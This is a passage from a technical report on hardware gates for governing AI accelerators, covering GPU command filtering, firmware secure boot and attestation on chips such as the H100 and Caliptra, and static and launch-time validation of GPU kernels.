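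Volos and colleagues could not alter NVIDIA's hardware, so they emulated the new functions with help from the host. They estimate a slowdown of 17% to 33%, mostly from encryption, which a gate might not need. The larger obstacle is that only the manufacturer can change a command processor. Graviton's rule would also be wrong for governance, because it accepts any command from whoever holds the key, and that is the user.

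Software on the host can intercept commands before they reach the link. *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) describes a small hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, that controls the GPU's command buffer, registers and DMA memory. The hypervisor lets only one protected application use them at a time, and it does not rely on the GPU driver. It has about 3,800 lines of code, few enough for the researchers to prove some of its security properties mathematically. Deep-learning programs ran 13.1% slower on average. Honeycomb, the system for AMD GPUs, also monitors GPU kernel launches.

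Such monitors are easy to install and can use all the host's information about its queues, but they depend on the host's owner leaving them in place. Wu and colleagues exclude physical attacks and assume a cooperative cloud company. An owner subject to a governance rule might start the machine without the monitor, so the accelerator would have to refuse all work until it received proof that the right monitor was running, which again requires the manufacturer's help.

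### Keeping the host away from raw commands

A gate has less to decode if the host never sends GPU commands. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called HETEE that works this way. Its controller is a complete computer with its own processor and memory, and it runs the accelerator's driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software. The host can send the controller only three kinds of message, through a queue in the controller's memory. A configuration task requests accelerators, a command task delivers a program, and a data task delivers the program's input. The controller runs the program, which launches the kernels, and returns the results.

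An approver could sign the whole program in a command task, and the controller could check the signature before starting it. The command formats would not matter, because the controller's driver would produce the commands. But the gate would then contain a large, proprietary driver and any flaws in it, and would need updating whenever the driver did. The user's program would also run on the gate's processor. HETEE separates such programs with containers, an operating-system feature with weaker isolation than separate hardware. A governance gate would probably need to run them on a second processor.

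HETEE uses a PCIe switch to move accelerators between the controller and the ordinary host so that they don't stand idle. At each move, the controller must clear whatever the last user left on the accelerator. Zhu and colleagues found that switching the power off cleared it most effectively but took minutes, whereas a software reset took about a second and may have missed some of the chip's internal storage. A governance gate that allowed unrestricted use between approved jobs would involve the same tradeoff between speed and thoroughness. In tests of a partial HETEE prototype, throughput fell by 12.34% for inference (running a finished model) and 9.87% for training.

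Record-and-replay is stricter because it permits only command sequences recorded beforehand. In *GPUReplay* (2021), a developer runs a workload once with the full driver and logs every interaction between the processor and the GPU, including register accesses and the memory that holds commands and kernels. A small program, the replayer, can then repeat the sequence on new input without the driver. It first checks which registers the recording uses, which memory the GPU could reach and how much memory the job needs. It does not check whether the computation is the right one. In a later version, *Safe and Practical GPU Computation in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2023), a trusted cloud service signs each recording, and the device verifies the signature before replay.

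*Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021) explains that replaying a recording works for neural networks because many of them perform the same operations in the same order every time. Nothing has to be compiled during the run, and one recording can cover every job the network runs on the GPU. On Arm's Mali phone GPUs, replay took 25% less time than ordinary execution. A signed recording is useful to a gate because it covers a whole sequence of launches with their arguments, and the gate can recognise it without understanding the commands.

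However, recordings are inflexible. A recording may fail even on a different GPU from the same family, because details such as the number of cores and the page table format vary. Park and Lin counted around 80 models of phone GPU in use. This would be less of a problem in data centres, which have fewer types of accelerator, but a language model server handles requests of many lengths in batches of many sizes. An approver would have to sign a recording for each combination of length and batch size, or the operator would have to pad requests to a few fixed sizes and waste some computation.

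Recordings also omit the model's weights, which count as input. This helps privacy, because the cloud service that makes a recording never sees the model. But a gate that approved a recording would admit any weights that fitted the same network, including those of a model the approver had never examined. The gate would need a separate hash of the weights to prevent this.

### Checking a copy

If a gate approves a command in the host's memory and then signals the accelerator to fetch it, the host can still change the command between the check and the fetch. The accelerator might then receive a command that the gate never examined. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The standard remedy is for the gate to make a private copy of the command, check it and give the accelerator only that copy.

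Linux already does this for the VideoCore IV, the GPU in early Raspberry Pi computers. No hardware limits which parts of the computer's memory that GPU can access, so a malicious graphics program could use it to read or overwrite the operating system. According to the comments in the Linux kernel's *vc4 validate*, the driver admits only listed types of command and checks that each address lies within the buffers the job refers to. As it validates the commands, it writes them to separate memory, and the GPU reads them from there.

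The developers made an exception for the lists of commands that render an image. The Linux kernel's *drm/vc4 Broadcom VC4 Graphics Driver* explains that these lists are hard to validate correctly and slow to check, but they have few valid forms, so the driver builds them itself. A governance gate could handle simple operations the same way. For a memory copy, it could take the source, destination and length from the host and build the command itself, so the command would contain no unexpected fields.

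A relay on the link passes on the same bytes it checks. It still has to hold the first part of a command until the rest arrives, and if the accelerator fetches the same buffer again, the relay must check the new reply or supply its earlier copy. A gate that only inspects the host's memory has a harder task, because the buffer could change after the check. Yan and colleagues got a stable view by pausing the driver at the doorbell, which was enough for their measurements. On an uncooperative host, other processor cores could still change the buffer during the pause, so the gate would need its own copy.

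Copying commands should use little of the link's capacity. At about 340 bytes each, 45,000 launches a second would take roughly 15 MB a second, or about 0.01% of capacity. Delay is the greater concern, because each launch may have to wait while the gate collects and decodes its command.

The same problem arises for anything a command refers to by address. If the gate approves a kernel when the host loads it, the approval should lapse as soon as a later transfer writes to the same memory or a page-table change maps the kernel's address to different memory. A running kernel can write to the accelerator's memory without using the host link, so the pages holding approved code should also be read-only to other kernels.

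A gate needs to check the order of messages as well as their content. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver encrypts its messages to the GSP but leaves the queue's read and write positions unprotected in shared memory. Gu and colleagues concluded that someone in control of the host could use those positions to reorder, repeat or omit messages without altering any of them. They recommend encrypting the positions too. A gate could provide similar protection by keeping its own copy of the queue and releasing each message once, in order.

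### Restricting configuration commands

Configuration needs its own rules because the chip's settings affect the meaning of every other command. The simplest policy for registers is to allow writes only to listed addresses, and to limit the values where they matter. Park and Lin found that reads made up over 95% of register accesses on the phone GPUs they tested. Most reads are harmless, but reading an interrupt register, for example, may clear the interrupt, so the gate would need a list for reads too.

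NVIDIA has built a filter of this kind into the H100. In confidential mode, a firewall called the BAR0 Decoupler blocks the host from most of the chip's registers, which the host reaches through an address range called BAR0. In the slides for their study, Gu and colleagues describe it as hiding 99.78% of control registers. That figure is the share of locations that returned zero when they scanned the range with confidential mode on, and many of those locations may have no register behind them. A fairer measure is the number of locations that returned a value other than zero or an error, which fell by 99.7%, from about 333,000 with the mode off to 1,042 with it on.

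The test covered only reads, and a location that reads as zero could in principle still accept a write. NVIDIA says the firewall blocks unauthorised access to most registers and leaves a few open for managing the GPU. Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain what the remaining 1,042 locations do and why the host needs them. An approver would need the same information before relying on the firewall.

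Even with the registers closed, the driver still sends much of the configuration as messages to the GSP. Gu and colleagues decoded these messages with definitions from NVIDIA's software development kit. A gate could use such definitions to admit the message types that ordinary work requires and refuse the rest. It would also have to check the parameters, because one message type may allow both harmless and harmful settings. In confidential mode, the driver encrypts the parameters, so the gate could not read them without a key.

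The firewall also depends on the H100's confidential mode setting, which can be stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU. A change to the setting takes effect at the next reset. The gate would have to block any request to turn the mode off, and after every reset it would need a new attestation report from the accelerator before letting the first kernel through.

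## How is firmware checked before it runs?

An accelerator's own firmware produces its attestation report, so the report is only as trustworthy as the firmware. Firmware also controls how the chip runs everything the gate admits. Altered firmware could give an approved kernel access to memory it should never reach, or start work that never crossed the host link. An approver therefore has to decide which firmware is acceptable before deciding about kernels. Manufacturers have already built much of the mechanism for checking firmware, because they want to keep malicious code out of their products.

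### From a fixed key to running code

Software can check the signature on firmware, but something has to check that software too. Chip designers end this chain of checks with a root of trust, a small program in read-only memory. The factory fixes the program in the silicon, along with a key or the hash of a key. Nobody can change either one afterwards, so the chip can run the program and trust the key without checking them first.

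In secure boot, the fixed program loads the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the maker's signature is valid. That firmware then checks the next piece the same way, and so on until the whole chip is working. Engineers call this a chain of trust. If one stage admits bad code, every later check is worthless because the bad code performs it.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, describes a typical way for a chip to recognise approved signing keys. The factory programs hashes of the permitted public keys into fuses, which are one-time switches on the chip. Each firmware image includes a public key, and the chip checks that key against the stored hashes before using it to verify the signature. Without this check, anyone could sign firmware with a new key and supply the matching public key in the same file. If a private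 key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke the matching public key and move to the next one.

Each stage can also measure the next, which means computing and recording its hash. Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware without relying on an outside verifier, but it leaves no evidence of which signed version ran. Measurements provide that evidence, and an attestation report is mostly a signed list of them.

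### Old firmware with a valid signature

Suppose version 7 of some firmware has a security flaw and version 8 repairs it. The maker's signature on version 7 is still valid, so secure boot alone would let an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this. As Petrie and Aarne explain, the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses firmware with a lower one.

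Caliptra uses a separate security version number to prevent rollback to vulnerable firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, the number rises only when a release fixes a security-critical problem, so an owner can still undo an update that causes other problems. It was zero for every release up to 2.1. The certificates that a Caliptra chip generates contain the minimum security version set in its fuses and the security version of the running firmware. They also include the setting of a fuse that disables rollback protection, so a remote verifier can tell if someone has turned it off.

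Google's Titan chips, which guard many of the company's servers, sit between a processor and the flash memory that holds its firmware. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes them as checking the firmware's signature and security version number. The version check helps protect against attackers and, according to Google's account of its wider security hardware, is also meant to stop anyone from accidentally reinstalling buggy old firmware.

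An approver needs more than a minimum version. A minimum of version 8 blocks version 7 but admits version 9 as soon as the maker signs it, even if the approver has not examined it. Raising a minimum stored in fuses is also irreversible, so the device cannot return to version 7 if version 8 turns out to be worse. An allowlist in the gate can exclude both older and newer versions, and the approver can revise it.

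### Starting an H100

NVIDIA has published little about how its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, start up. Gu and colleagues pieced the sequence together from the open parts of the driver, from patents and from a post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's forum:

1. Some boards have a separate security controller, Microchip's CEC1736. It checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which is the GPU's internal root of trust. The FSP's read-only code checks the same firmware again.
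2. The driver on the host unpacks two images into ordinary, unprotected memory. One is a small loader and the other is the main program for the GSP, the processor that controls the GPU.
3. The driver tells the FSP where to find the loader. The FSP copies it, verifies NVIDIA's signature and starts it.
4. The loader sets aside GPU memory for the main program, copies it in, verifies it and starts the GSP at the program's first instruction.
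5. The GSP starts SEC2, another security processor, which handles parts of the confidential mode. This step happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

In steps 3 and 4 the copying comes before the checking, the same precaution that a gate has to take with commands.

On the previous generation, Ampere, the driver had to run several pieces of code on two processors. The Linux kernel documentation describes the Hopper procedure as a single exchange of messages with the FSP, which leaves an approver with less to examine. Later generations may not be as simple, because Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell on. An approver would have to study the chain again for each generation.

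A gate on the host link could hash both images as the GPU fetched them and check the hashes against the approver's allowlist, without relying on NVIDIA's checks. It would miss the FSP's firmware because the FSP finishes its own start-up before the driver loads. The gate would have to query the chip for information about that firmware.

### Asking a chip what it is running

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that firmware with a valid signature may still contain vulnerabilities, or its maker may have withdrawn its approval. They add that anyone with access to the host can change the GPU's security settings. NVIDIA uses attestation to address both problems.

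The messages follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. One party, the requester, puts questions to a device:

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version, on the features both support and on the algorithms they will use.
2. The requester asks for hashes of the device's certificate chains. If it already holds a chain with the same hash, it can skip the next step.
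3. It asks for the chain itself and checks each signature, up to a root certificate that it already trusts.
4. It sends a random number for the device to sign. Anyone can copy a certificate, but only the real device has the matching private key.
5. It asks for measurements and sends another random number. The device signs its answer together with that number, so nobody can pass off last month's report as today's.

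SPDM can also set up keys for encrypted traffic.

The H100's chain has five certificates, and the key for each one signs the next. The first is NVIDIA's root certificate, the second covers the chip model, and the third belongs to the facility that issues device identities. The fourth belongs to the individual GPU, and its private key corresponds to the secret fused into the chip. The fifth belongs to the key that signs reports. The chip derives this reporting key from its secret and measurements of its firmware.

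The driver supplies three of the five certificates, including the root. Because a malicious driver could supply a false root and a matching chain, NVIDIA's verification software replaces the supplied root with its own copy. It then queries an NVIDIA online service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The report identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (firmware stored with the GPU). The verifier then downloads a signed file of NVIDIA's reference values for each and compares the measurements with those values.

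NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the verifier can return. A gate should require results showing that secure boot is on and that the chip's debugging facilities are off. Debugging must be off because a debugger can change a running program after the chip has measured it.

Others besides NVIDIA can run the verifier. Intel runs a service that checks reports from the H100 and the newer B200, so an approver could presumably run one too.

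### Caliptra and the standards around it

Roots of trust have tended to be proprietary and to differ between chips. In 2022 Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded Caliptra to provide one that any manufacturer could build into its chips. It began in the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-centre operators and suppliers agree on hardware designs. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source chip design group, now hosts the hardware design and the firmware. Major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote of the founders, according to CHIPS Alliance's slides *Caliptra* (2025), so any two of the four can block a decision.

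OCP's attestation specification requires a device to have a cryptographic identity for signing its reports. Caliptra can supply the identity and the signatures, and SPDM can carry the requests and responses. OCP also runs a programme of independent firmware reviews, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE).

CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the Caliptra hardware design in October 2025. It was still the latest release in August 2026, when contributors were working on version 2.2. In *Caliptra 2.1*, Microsoft's Bryankel (2025) reports that the complete block has 1,640,145 logic gates. At about four transistors per gate, and excluding the block's memory, that is less than 0.01% of the transistors in an H100.

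Caliptra has two modes. In passive mode, the chip's other firmware measures each component as it loads and passes the hashes to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. In subsystem mode, Caliptra receives the firmware first and authorises each piece before it runs.

#### An identity for each layer

Caliptra gives each layer of firmware its own key, and the key depends on the code. The factory gives every chip a random secret. At start-up, the hardware and the read-only code derive a device secret *s*₀ from it. They then compute

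*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, hash of the first firmware and the chip's security state),

where HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key. The first firmware mixes *s*₁ with the hash of the main firmware to get *s*₂, passes on *s*₂ and keeps *s*₁ to itself. Each secret produces a key pair, and each layer signs a certificate for the next.

Changing a single bit of the first firmware completely changes *s*₁, *s*₂ and both keys. The altered firmware can't sign with the old keys because it never receives the secrets used to derive them. Unlocking the chip for debugging also changes the security state, and Caliptra erases its secrets before opening the debugging port.

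The owner can add its own randomness to *s*₀, in two 16-byte slots that accept data only once. This protects against someone who copied the factory's secret before delivery, because the copy no longer yields the right keys.

Each certificate has two signatures, and a forger would have to defeat both. One uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break, and the other uses ML-DSA-87, which experts expect to resist quantum computers. The ML-DSA-87 signature is much larger, at 4,627 bytes compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature. Hopper's check on the GSP loader uses a 3,072-bit RSA key, which is not quantum-resistant. That could matter for a gate meant to last many years, since nobody can replace the read-only code in a finished chip. Microchip, which makes the external controller in NVIDIA's chain, now sells controllers that support post-quantum signatures.

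#### Which accelerators have it

None of the documents examined here from Caliptra's four founders names an accelerator model that contains it. Google came closest in September 2024, when it said Caliptra helps build trust in the firmware of chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", but it did not say which ones. In slides on its Ironwood TPU, Google (2025) lists an integrated root of trust without calling it Caliptra, and ServeTheHome (2025) adds only that the chip has secure boot and secure debugging.

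Among AI accelerators, Google's TPUs seem the most likely to include Caliptra, though an approver would need Google to confirm it. AMD (2026) announced secure boot for its MI400 series without mentioning Caliptra. NVIDIA gave a supportive statement when the Open Compute Project introduced Caliptra in 2022, but Hopper and Blackwell use NVIDIA's own root of trust, the FSP. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no products. Axiado says its server security chip includes Caliptra, but that chip is not an AI accelerator.

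### Signed, reviewed or approved

Present-day accelerators enforce only the vendor's signature. An H100, for example, checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware before accepting it. An approver may also want to know whether an independent expert has examined the firmware, since NVIDIA could sign an update that mistakenly introduced a serious flaw. The approver may also want to know whether the body that sets the rules has agreed to the firmware's use, since a reviewer could find no flaws in an update that removed a counter a treaty depended on.

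Under SAFE, a manufacturer hires an approved security firm to review the firmware's source code and issue a short report tied to the firmware's hash. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra this way, looking among other things for ways to drop a measurement without leaving a trace. It found 26 vulnerabilities, all of which the developers addressed before the report came out. Finding that many in a small and deliberately simple component suggests that a vendor's signature is a weak guarantee for firmware that is tens of megabytes in size.

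The reviewer then has to confirm that the file NVIDIA signs was compiled from the source code. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date. In a reproducible build, the developer removes such differences, so anyone with the code and the same tools gets the same file and therefore the same hash. Gu and colleagues note that most of the software behind NVIDIA's confidential mode is closed, so outsiders cannot make this check for the H100. A company unwilling to publish its code could let inspectors compile it on the company's premises and take away only the hash.

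The hash also has to be public, or a vendor could give different customers different firmware. A talk from Microsoft and KonaSense, listed by CHIPS Alliance (2026) in the programme for OCP's October 2026 summit, proposes a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The log would cover firmware for servers' management controllers, with a separate entry for each software package. Such logs usually combine their entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 960 bytes. A gate could require this proof for accelerator firmware as well.

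Approval needs a second signature, or countersignature, from the governance body, and a device that refuses firmware without it. Caliptra firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the chip's "owner", and the owner's signature could serve as the countersignature. If the chip's designers include fuses for a hash of the owner's public key, Caliptra will not start firmware that lacks the matching signature. Without those fuses, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image, so whoever supplies the image could choose the key. Caliptra's certificates cover the key, so a verifier could still detect the wrong one.

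For governance, the second key would have to belong to the approver and be in the fuses before delivery. The requirement would also have to cover the accelerator's other firmware, not only Caliptra's. Petrie and Aarne want something similar for the guarantee processor, which would accept an update only if enough of the designated parties had approved it. Different kinds of update could need different approvers.

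In the simplest version, the approver signs a list of acceptable measurements and the gate enforces it, without needing the accelerator maker's agreement. If each hash takes 48 bytes, the 64 records in an H100's report come to 3,072 bytes, so a megabyte would hold more than 300 approved combinations of firmware and settings. The approver could start from NVIDIA's reference files and leave out versions it had not examined. It could not add firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, because the chip would still refuse to run it.

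### Making the chip report before it works

NVIDIA's confidential mode already includes a pause of the right kind. After a successful check, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state. For governance, the decision would have to pass from the user to the gate:

1. After a reset, the gate admits only what the chip needs to start up and answer questions. It hashes the firmware images as they pass and blocks any that are not on its list.
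2. The gate sends a new random number and asks for a report. The driver can carry the messages, since it cannot forge the chip's signature.
3. The gate checks the certificates against a root stored in its own memory, then the signature and the random number.
4. It compares the measurements with the approver's list and confirms that secure boot is on and debugging is off.
5. If everything agrees, it begins to admit kernels. It stops after any reset or loss of power, or when the report reaches an age the approver has set, and starts again from the beginning.

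A genuine report could come from the wrong chip, because a driver might forward the questions to an approved GPU elsewhere instead of the one behind the gate. The gate should therefore record its own accelerator's identity at installation and accept reports only from that chip.

Revocation is harder to automate. NVIDIA can put a certificate on temporary hold, and its verifier then adds a warning to the result. The approver has to decide beforehand whether such a warning stops the chip, and what happens if the gate can't reach the revocation service. Stopping work would let a network fault, or NVIDIA itself, halt a data centre, but carrying on would let an owner evade a revocation by cutting the connection. A grace period of a few days would limit both risks.

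### Where the evidence is weak

All of these checks depend on the manufacturer. The certificates lead back to NVIDIA, which also signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. Anyone who controlled its signing keys, including a government with power over the company, could certify a chip that reported falsely, and the reports would pass every check above. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing. After two studies, Gu and colleagues still could not tell which processor on the H100 produces the report. NVIDIA's patents suggest it is SEC2, while a talk by its engineers suggests it is the FSP.

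An open design such as Caliptra would be easier for outsiders to check. The approver could also issue each chip a new identity. CHIPS Alliance expects version 1.5 of SPDM to include standard messages for this, though so far they are intended for data-centre operators and their tenants. The approver would still have to rely on the chip's factory identity once, when registering the new one, and should do this somewhere the owner can't interfere.

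Openness doesn't help if the hashes are false. In Caliptra's passive mode, other firmware supplies most of the measurements. The specification lists false measurements from the rest of the chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure. Subsystem mode is safer here because Caliptra itself handles the firmware.

Start-up measurements also don't detect later changes. If someone exploits a flaw in running firmware, the hash from start-up stays the same. Hardware can reduce this risk by making the code's memory read-only after loading. The gate can also require the chip to restart between jobs, so that it loads a clean copy and reports its hash again.

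OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the read-only code of Caliptra 2.1 that affects updates made without a full restart. Firmware could change after Caliptra had verified it but before it was in place, and the chip would still report the hash of the verified version. An attacker would first need control of a neighbouring processor's firmware, and the entry rates the severity as medium. The developers have corrected the code, but the read-only memory in finished chips cannot be changed. Makers of those chips would have to protect the memory that holds new firmware before it is put in place, or require a full restart for every update.

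Physical attacks can make the check go wrong. A brief, well-timed disturbance to a chip's power supply can cause a processor error, and Petrie and Aarne report that on unprotected devices this can make a signature check pass when it should fail. The usual defence is to perform important steps more than once and compare the results. The Caliptra specification recommends this for critical decisions. It also recommends sensors for abnormal conditions and error checks on values read from the fuses.

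Deriving keys from the code provides a second safeguard. If a fault lets unsigned firmware past the signature check, the firmware's hash still goes into the next secret, so it receives the wrong keys and cannot produce an acceptable report. The attacker would have to corrupt the measurement as well. Caliptra is not designed to protect against someone who opens the chip's package, so a gate also needs the tamper-responsive enclosure if its owner might do that.

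## How can a gate decide whether a single kernel is acceptable?

Kernels come from more sources than firmware does, including NVIDIA's libraries, machine learning frameworks and a developer's own engineers. A gate could accept or reject a kernel based on where it came from, what its code can do, or how it behaves while it runs.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest test is to check the kernel's hash against an allowlist. This admits only exact copies of listed kernels, so the gate would refuse a copy with a single changed byte, such as a loop limit raised from 4,096 to 4,097.

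The same sensitivity makes a list of forbidden hashes almost useless, since any trivial change to a forbidden kernel produces a hash that isn't on the list. It also makes an allowlist laborious to maintain. Compiling the same source code for another GPU model or with a newer compiler usually produces different machine code, so the approver has to list each version.

The hash also has to cover more than the kernel's own instructions, because a kernel may call functions stored elsewhere in the same file, and someone could change one of those instead. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a monitoring system for NVIDIA chips, therefore hashes the kernel together with every function it can reach. Its prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that does not resist deliberate forgery, so a gate would need a cryptographic hash.

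An approver has less work to do if a trusted builder reviews a kernel's source code, compiles it and signs the result. Source code is much easier to review than machine code, but this approach relies on the compiler being correct. Mai and colleagues put AMD's compiler tools for one graphics card at two million lines of code. An error in them could turn harmless source code into harmful machine code, and the builder's signature would still be valid.

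Neither test shows that an approved kernel is the right one for the task. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot that normally runs an obstacle detector. Someone who controls the robot's software could substitute another legitimate model, also on the allowlist, that rarely reports an obstacle. They propose a separate policy for each place in the host program that launches a kernel, listing the hashes and numbers of threads allowed there. So far their prototype only records the launches, and a person has to compare them with the policy.

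This remedy would be hard to copy in a gate on the host link, because a launch command does not identify the line of the host program that produced it. The gate could still limit the number of threads for each kernel or restrict the order in which kernels run.

### Proving where a kernel can write

A stronger test, called static validation, analyses the machine code before it runs. Honeycomb, a system for AMD GPUs by Mai and colleagues, does this when an application loads its kernels. Its validator decodes the instructions and maps the paths that execution can take through them. It then checks that the kernel never reads a register before it is set, that every jump leads to a valid instruction, and that every memory access is allowed. Honeycomb divides an application's memory addresses into four regions with different access rules. For example, a kernel can freely use the private region but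 cannot write to the region that holds its code and arguments.

According to Lindenmeier and colleagues, NVIDIA's GPU memory has no setting that marks data as non-executable, so the chip can run bytes that a kernel has just written as data. A hash check at the gate would miss those bytes because they would never have crossed the host link as code. A validator that confines a kernel's jumps to that kernel's own read-only code prevents this for the kernels it approves. Lindenmeier and colleagues would like future chips to prevent it in hardware.

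To check memory accesses, the validator writes each address as a formula. The memory-filling kernel described earlier makes a good example. In Mai and colleagues' version, a launch runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one 4-byte number. Thread *t* of block *g* writes to

address = *base* + 4 × (256*g* + *t*),

where *base* is an argument giving the start of the region, *g* runs from 0 to 127 and *t* from 0 to 255. The formula is linear in *g* and *t*, so the highest address comes from the highest values of both:

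*base* + 4 × (256 × 127 + 255) = *base* + 131,068.

That write covers four bytes, so the last byte the kernel can touch is at *base* + 131,071.

Suppose the private region occupies addresses 0 to 999,999. The kernel stays inside it as long as *base* is no higher than 868,928. Because *base* is unknown during validation, the developer states this limit as a precondition, and Honeycomb checks it at every launch with a single comparison that covers all 32,768 writes. Honeycomb accepts a launch with *base* = 800,000 but refuses one with *base* = 900,000, because the last write would end at 1,031,071.

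The developer gains nothing by stating a false precondition. If the precondition is too loose, the proof fails when the kernel loads, and if the arguments violate it, the launch fails.

Real machine code complicates the formula. The fill kernel loads its block size from memory instead of containing the number 256, so the formula multiplies two unknowns and is no longer linear. The validator detects that the value comes from read-only memory and treats it as a constant. It also has to detect when the compiler has split one addition into two instructions.

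The validator cannot put a limit on an address that depends on values stored in a table, because it does not track those values. In the expression `a[b[i]]`, for example, the program looks up a number in table `b` and uses it as a position in table `a`. The developer has to add an instruction to the kernel that compares this position with the permitted range at run time, or the kernel fails validation.

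### How well it worked

Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb with 23 applications on an AMD RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card. Running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than with AMD's ordinary software (Honeycomb's simpler driver is sometimes faster). BERT, an early language model, ran 2% slower. Training NanoGPT, a small GPT-style model, showed no measurable slowdown, though the paper's abstract gives a slowdown of about 2% for both.

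The kernels in BERT needed no added run-time checks. Those in NanoGPT needed 44 for 7,202 memory instructions, and the checks were in sorting kernels that accounted for less than 0.02% of the running time. Analysis took about 30 milliseconds for the slowest kernel and 162 milliseconds for all of NanoGPT's kernels together.

With Honeycomb, an empty kernel took 25 microseconds to launch instead of 13, mostly because a monitor had to intercept the request. Checking the arguments of a matrix multiplication took 41 comparisons but only about 0.04 microseconds. A gate that already handles every command might avoid some of the interception delay.

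Honeycomb also reduces the amount of software that people have to trust. It has 82,738 lines of trusted code, including 12,299 in the validator. That total is about one-eighteenth of the roughly 1.5 million lines in the relevant parts of Linux and its AMD driver. Mai and colleagues kept the validator small by leaving out a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. A theorem prover would let the validator accept more kernels, but Z3, a well-known one, has about 525,000 lines of code and occasional errors.

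Honeycomb's advantage for governance is that it doesn't rely on the honesty of a kernel's author. Its threat model includes an attacker who can submit malicious kernels and tamper with the compiler, so the proof holds whoever wrote the code. However, Honeycomb proves only that a kernel is memory-safe, not what it is for. The validator accepted the kernels that train NanoGPT as well as those that run BERT, so it would not help a gate enforce a limit on training.

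### What no analyser can decide

Honeycomb has to refuse some harmless kernels, and better software could reduce the number but never eliminate it. This is because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property is a trivial one that all programs have or none do. Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of this in 1953.

Rice's theorem concerns a program's results, but a similar argument applies to memory accesses. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for memory safety. Take any program P that keeps to its own memory, and build a second program that runs P and then, if P ever finishes, writes to a forbidden address. The second program is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so the perfect checker could determine whether any such program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. (A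 real GPU has finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through every possible state, but there are far too many.)

The theorem rules out a checker that always gives a definite answer and is always right, but it allows one that sometimes returns "unknown", and a gate can refuse any kernel that gets that result. This burdens developers whose harmless kernels the checker cannot analyze. In one of Mai and colleagues' tests, the compiler had replaced −1−*x* with a single instruction that flips every bit of *x*. The result is the same, but the validator could not express the instruction as a formula, so the researchers had to rewrite the source code to prevent the substitution.

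Such refusals are less common than the theorem might suggest, because fast GPU code tends to be regular. GPUs work best when neighbouring threads use neighbouring addresses, which produces the linear formulas that the validator can handle. Jumps are mostly simple too. Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 77 compiled files for NVIDIA GPUs in *WARPGUARD*, which is a separate project from Lindenmeier and colleagues' despite the name. Of the 51,621 places where the code directs execution, fewer than 3% were returns from functions (1,343) or jumps or calls to an address computed at run time (160).

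The limit matters more for programs whose addresses depend on their data. Nine of the 19 scientific benchmarks in Mai and colleagues' test contained lookups that the validator could not follow. Some were in code for sparse matrices, which store only the non-zero entries. Software for serving large language models often finds stored text similarly, through a table of addresses, so it would probably need more run-time checks than BERT did.

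A gate also cannot determine a kernel's purpose from its code, even with a perfect analysis. Whether a matrix multiplication serves training or a customer's request depends on the data and on the kernels around it.

### When the verdict depends on the launch

Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Ultra-Fast Launch-Time Validation of Idempotency for GPU Kernels*, measured how often a kernel's arguments can change whether it is idempotent, meaning that running it again gives the same result. Idempotency would matter to a guarantee processor that spot-checked an accelerator by repeating its work, because the original inputs have to survive the first run.

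Their main example is a kernel that adds two lists of numbers and stores the sums in a third. Suppose each list has one entry, with *x* = 5, *y* = 2 and *z* = 3. If the kernel adds *y* and *z* and stores the sum in *x*, then *x* is 5 after every run. If a different launch makes the same kernel add *y* and *x* and store the sum in *x*, the first run gives 7 and the second gives 9. The code, and therefore its hash, is the same in both cases.

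*Microsecond-scale Dynamic Validation of Idempotency for GPU Kernels*, a 2024 preprint by Han, Shen and colleagues, reports that 490 of 547 kernels from two benchmark collections and four machine learning frameworks could be idempotent in one launch and non-idempotent in another. Only four of the 490 showed both behaviours in recordings of real applications, where 79% of launches were idempotent. For the other 486, the researchers produced the second behaviour by changing the addresses in the arguments. These constructed cases also matter for a gate, because the user of the chip chooses the arguments.

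Han and colleagues' remedy is a system called Picker, which analyses the kernel's machine code before the application runs and produces a small function that takes the launch arguments as input. At each launch, the function calculates the range of addresses that the kernel will read and the range that it will write. If the two ranges cannot overlap, the launch is idempotent. When addresses rise steadily with the thread number, the function only has to calculate them for the first and last threads.

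Picker's check took less than 5 microseconds for every launch, and less than 1 microsecond for about 90% of them. It never wrongly classified a launch as idempotent, but it missed 18.54% of those that were. Picker works on NVIDIA's machine code, so it can handle kernels whose source code the company keeps private.

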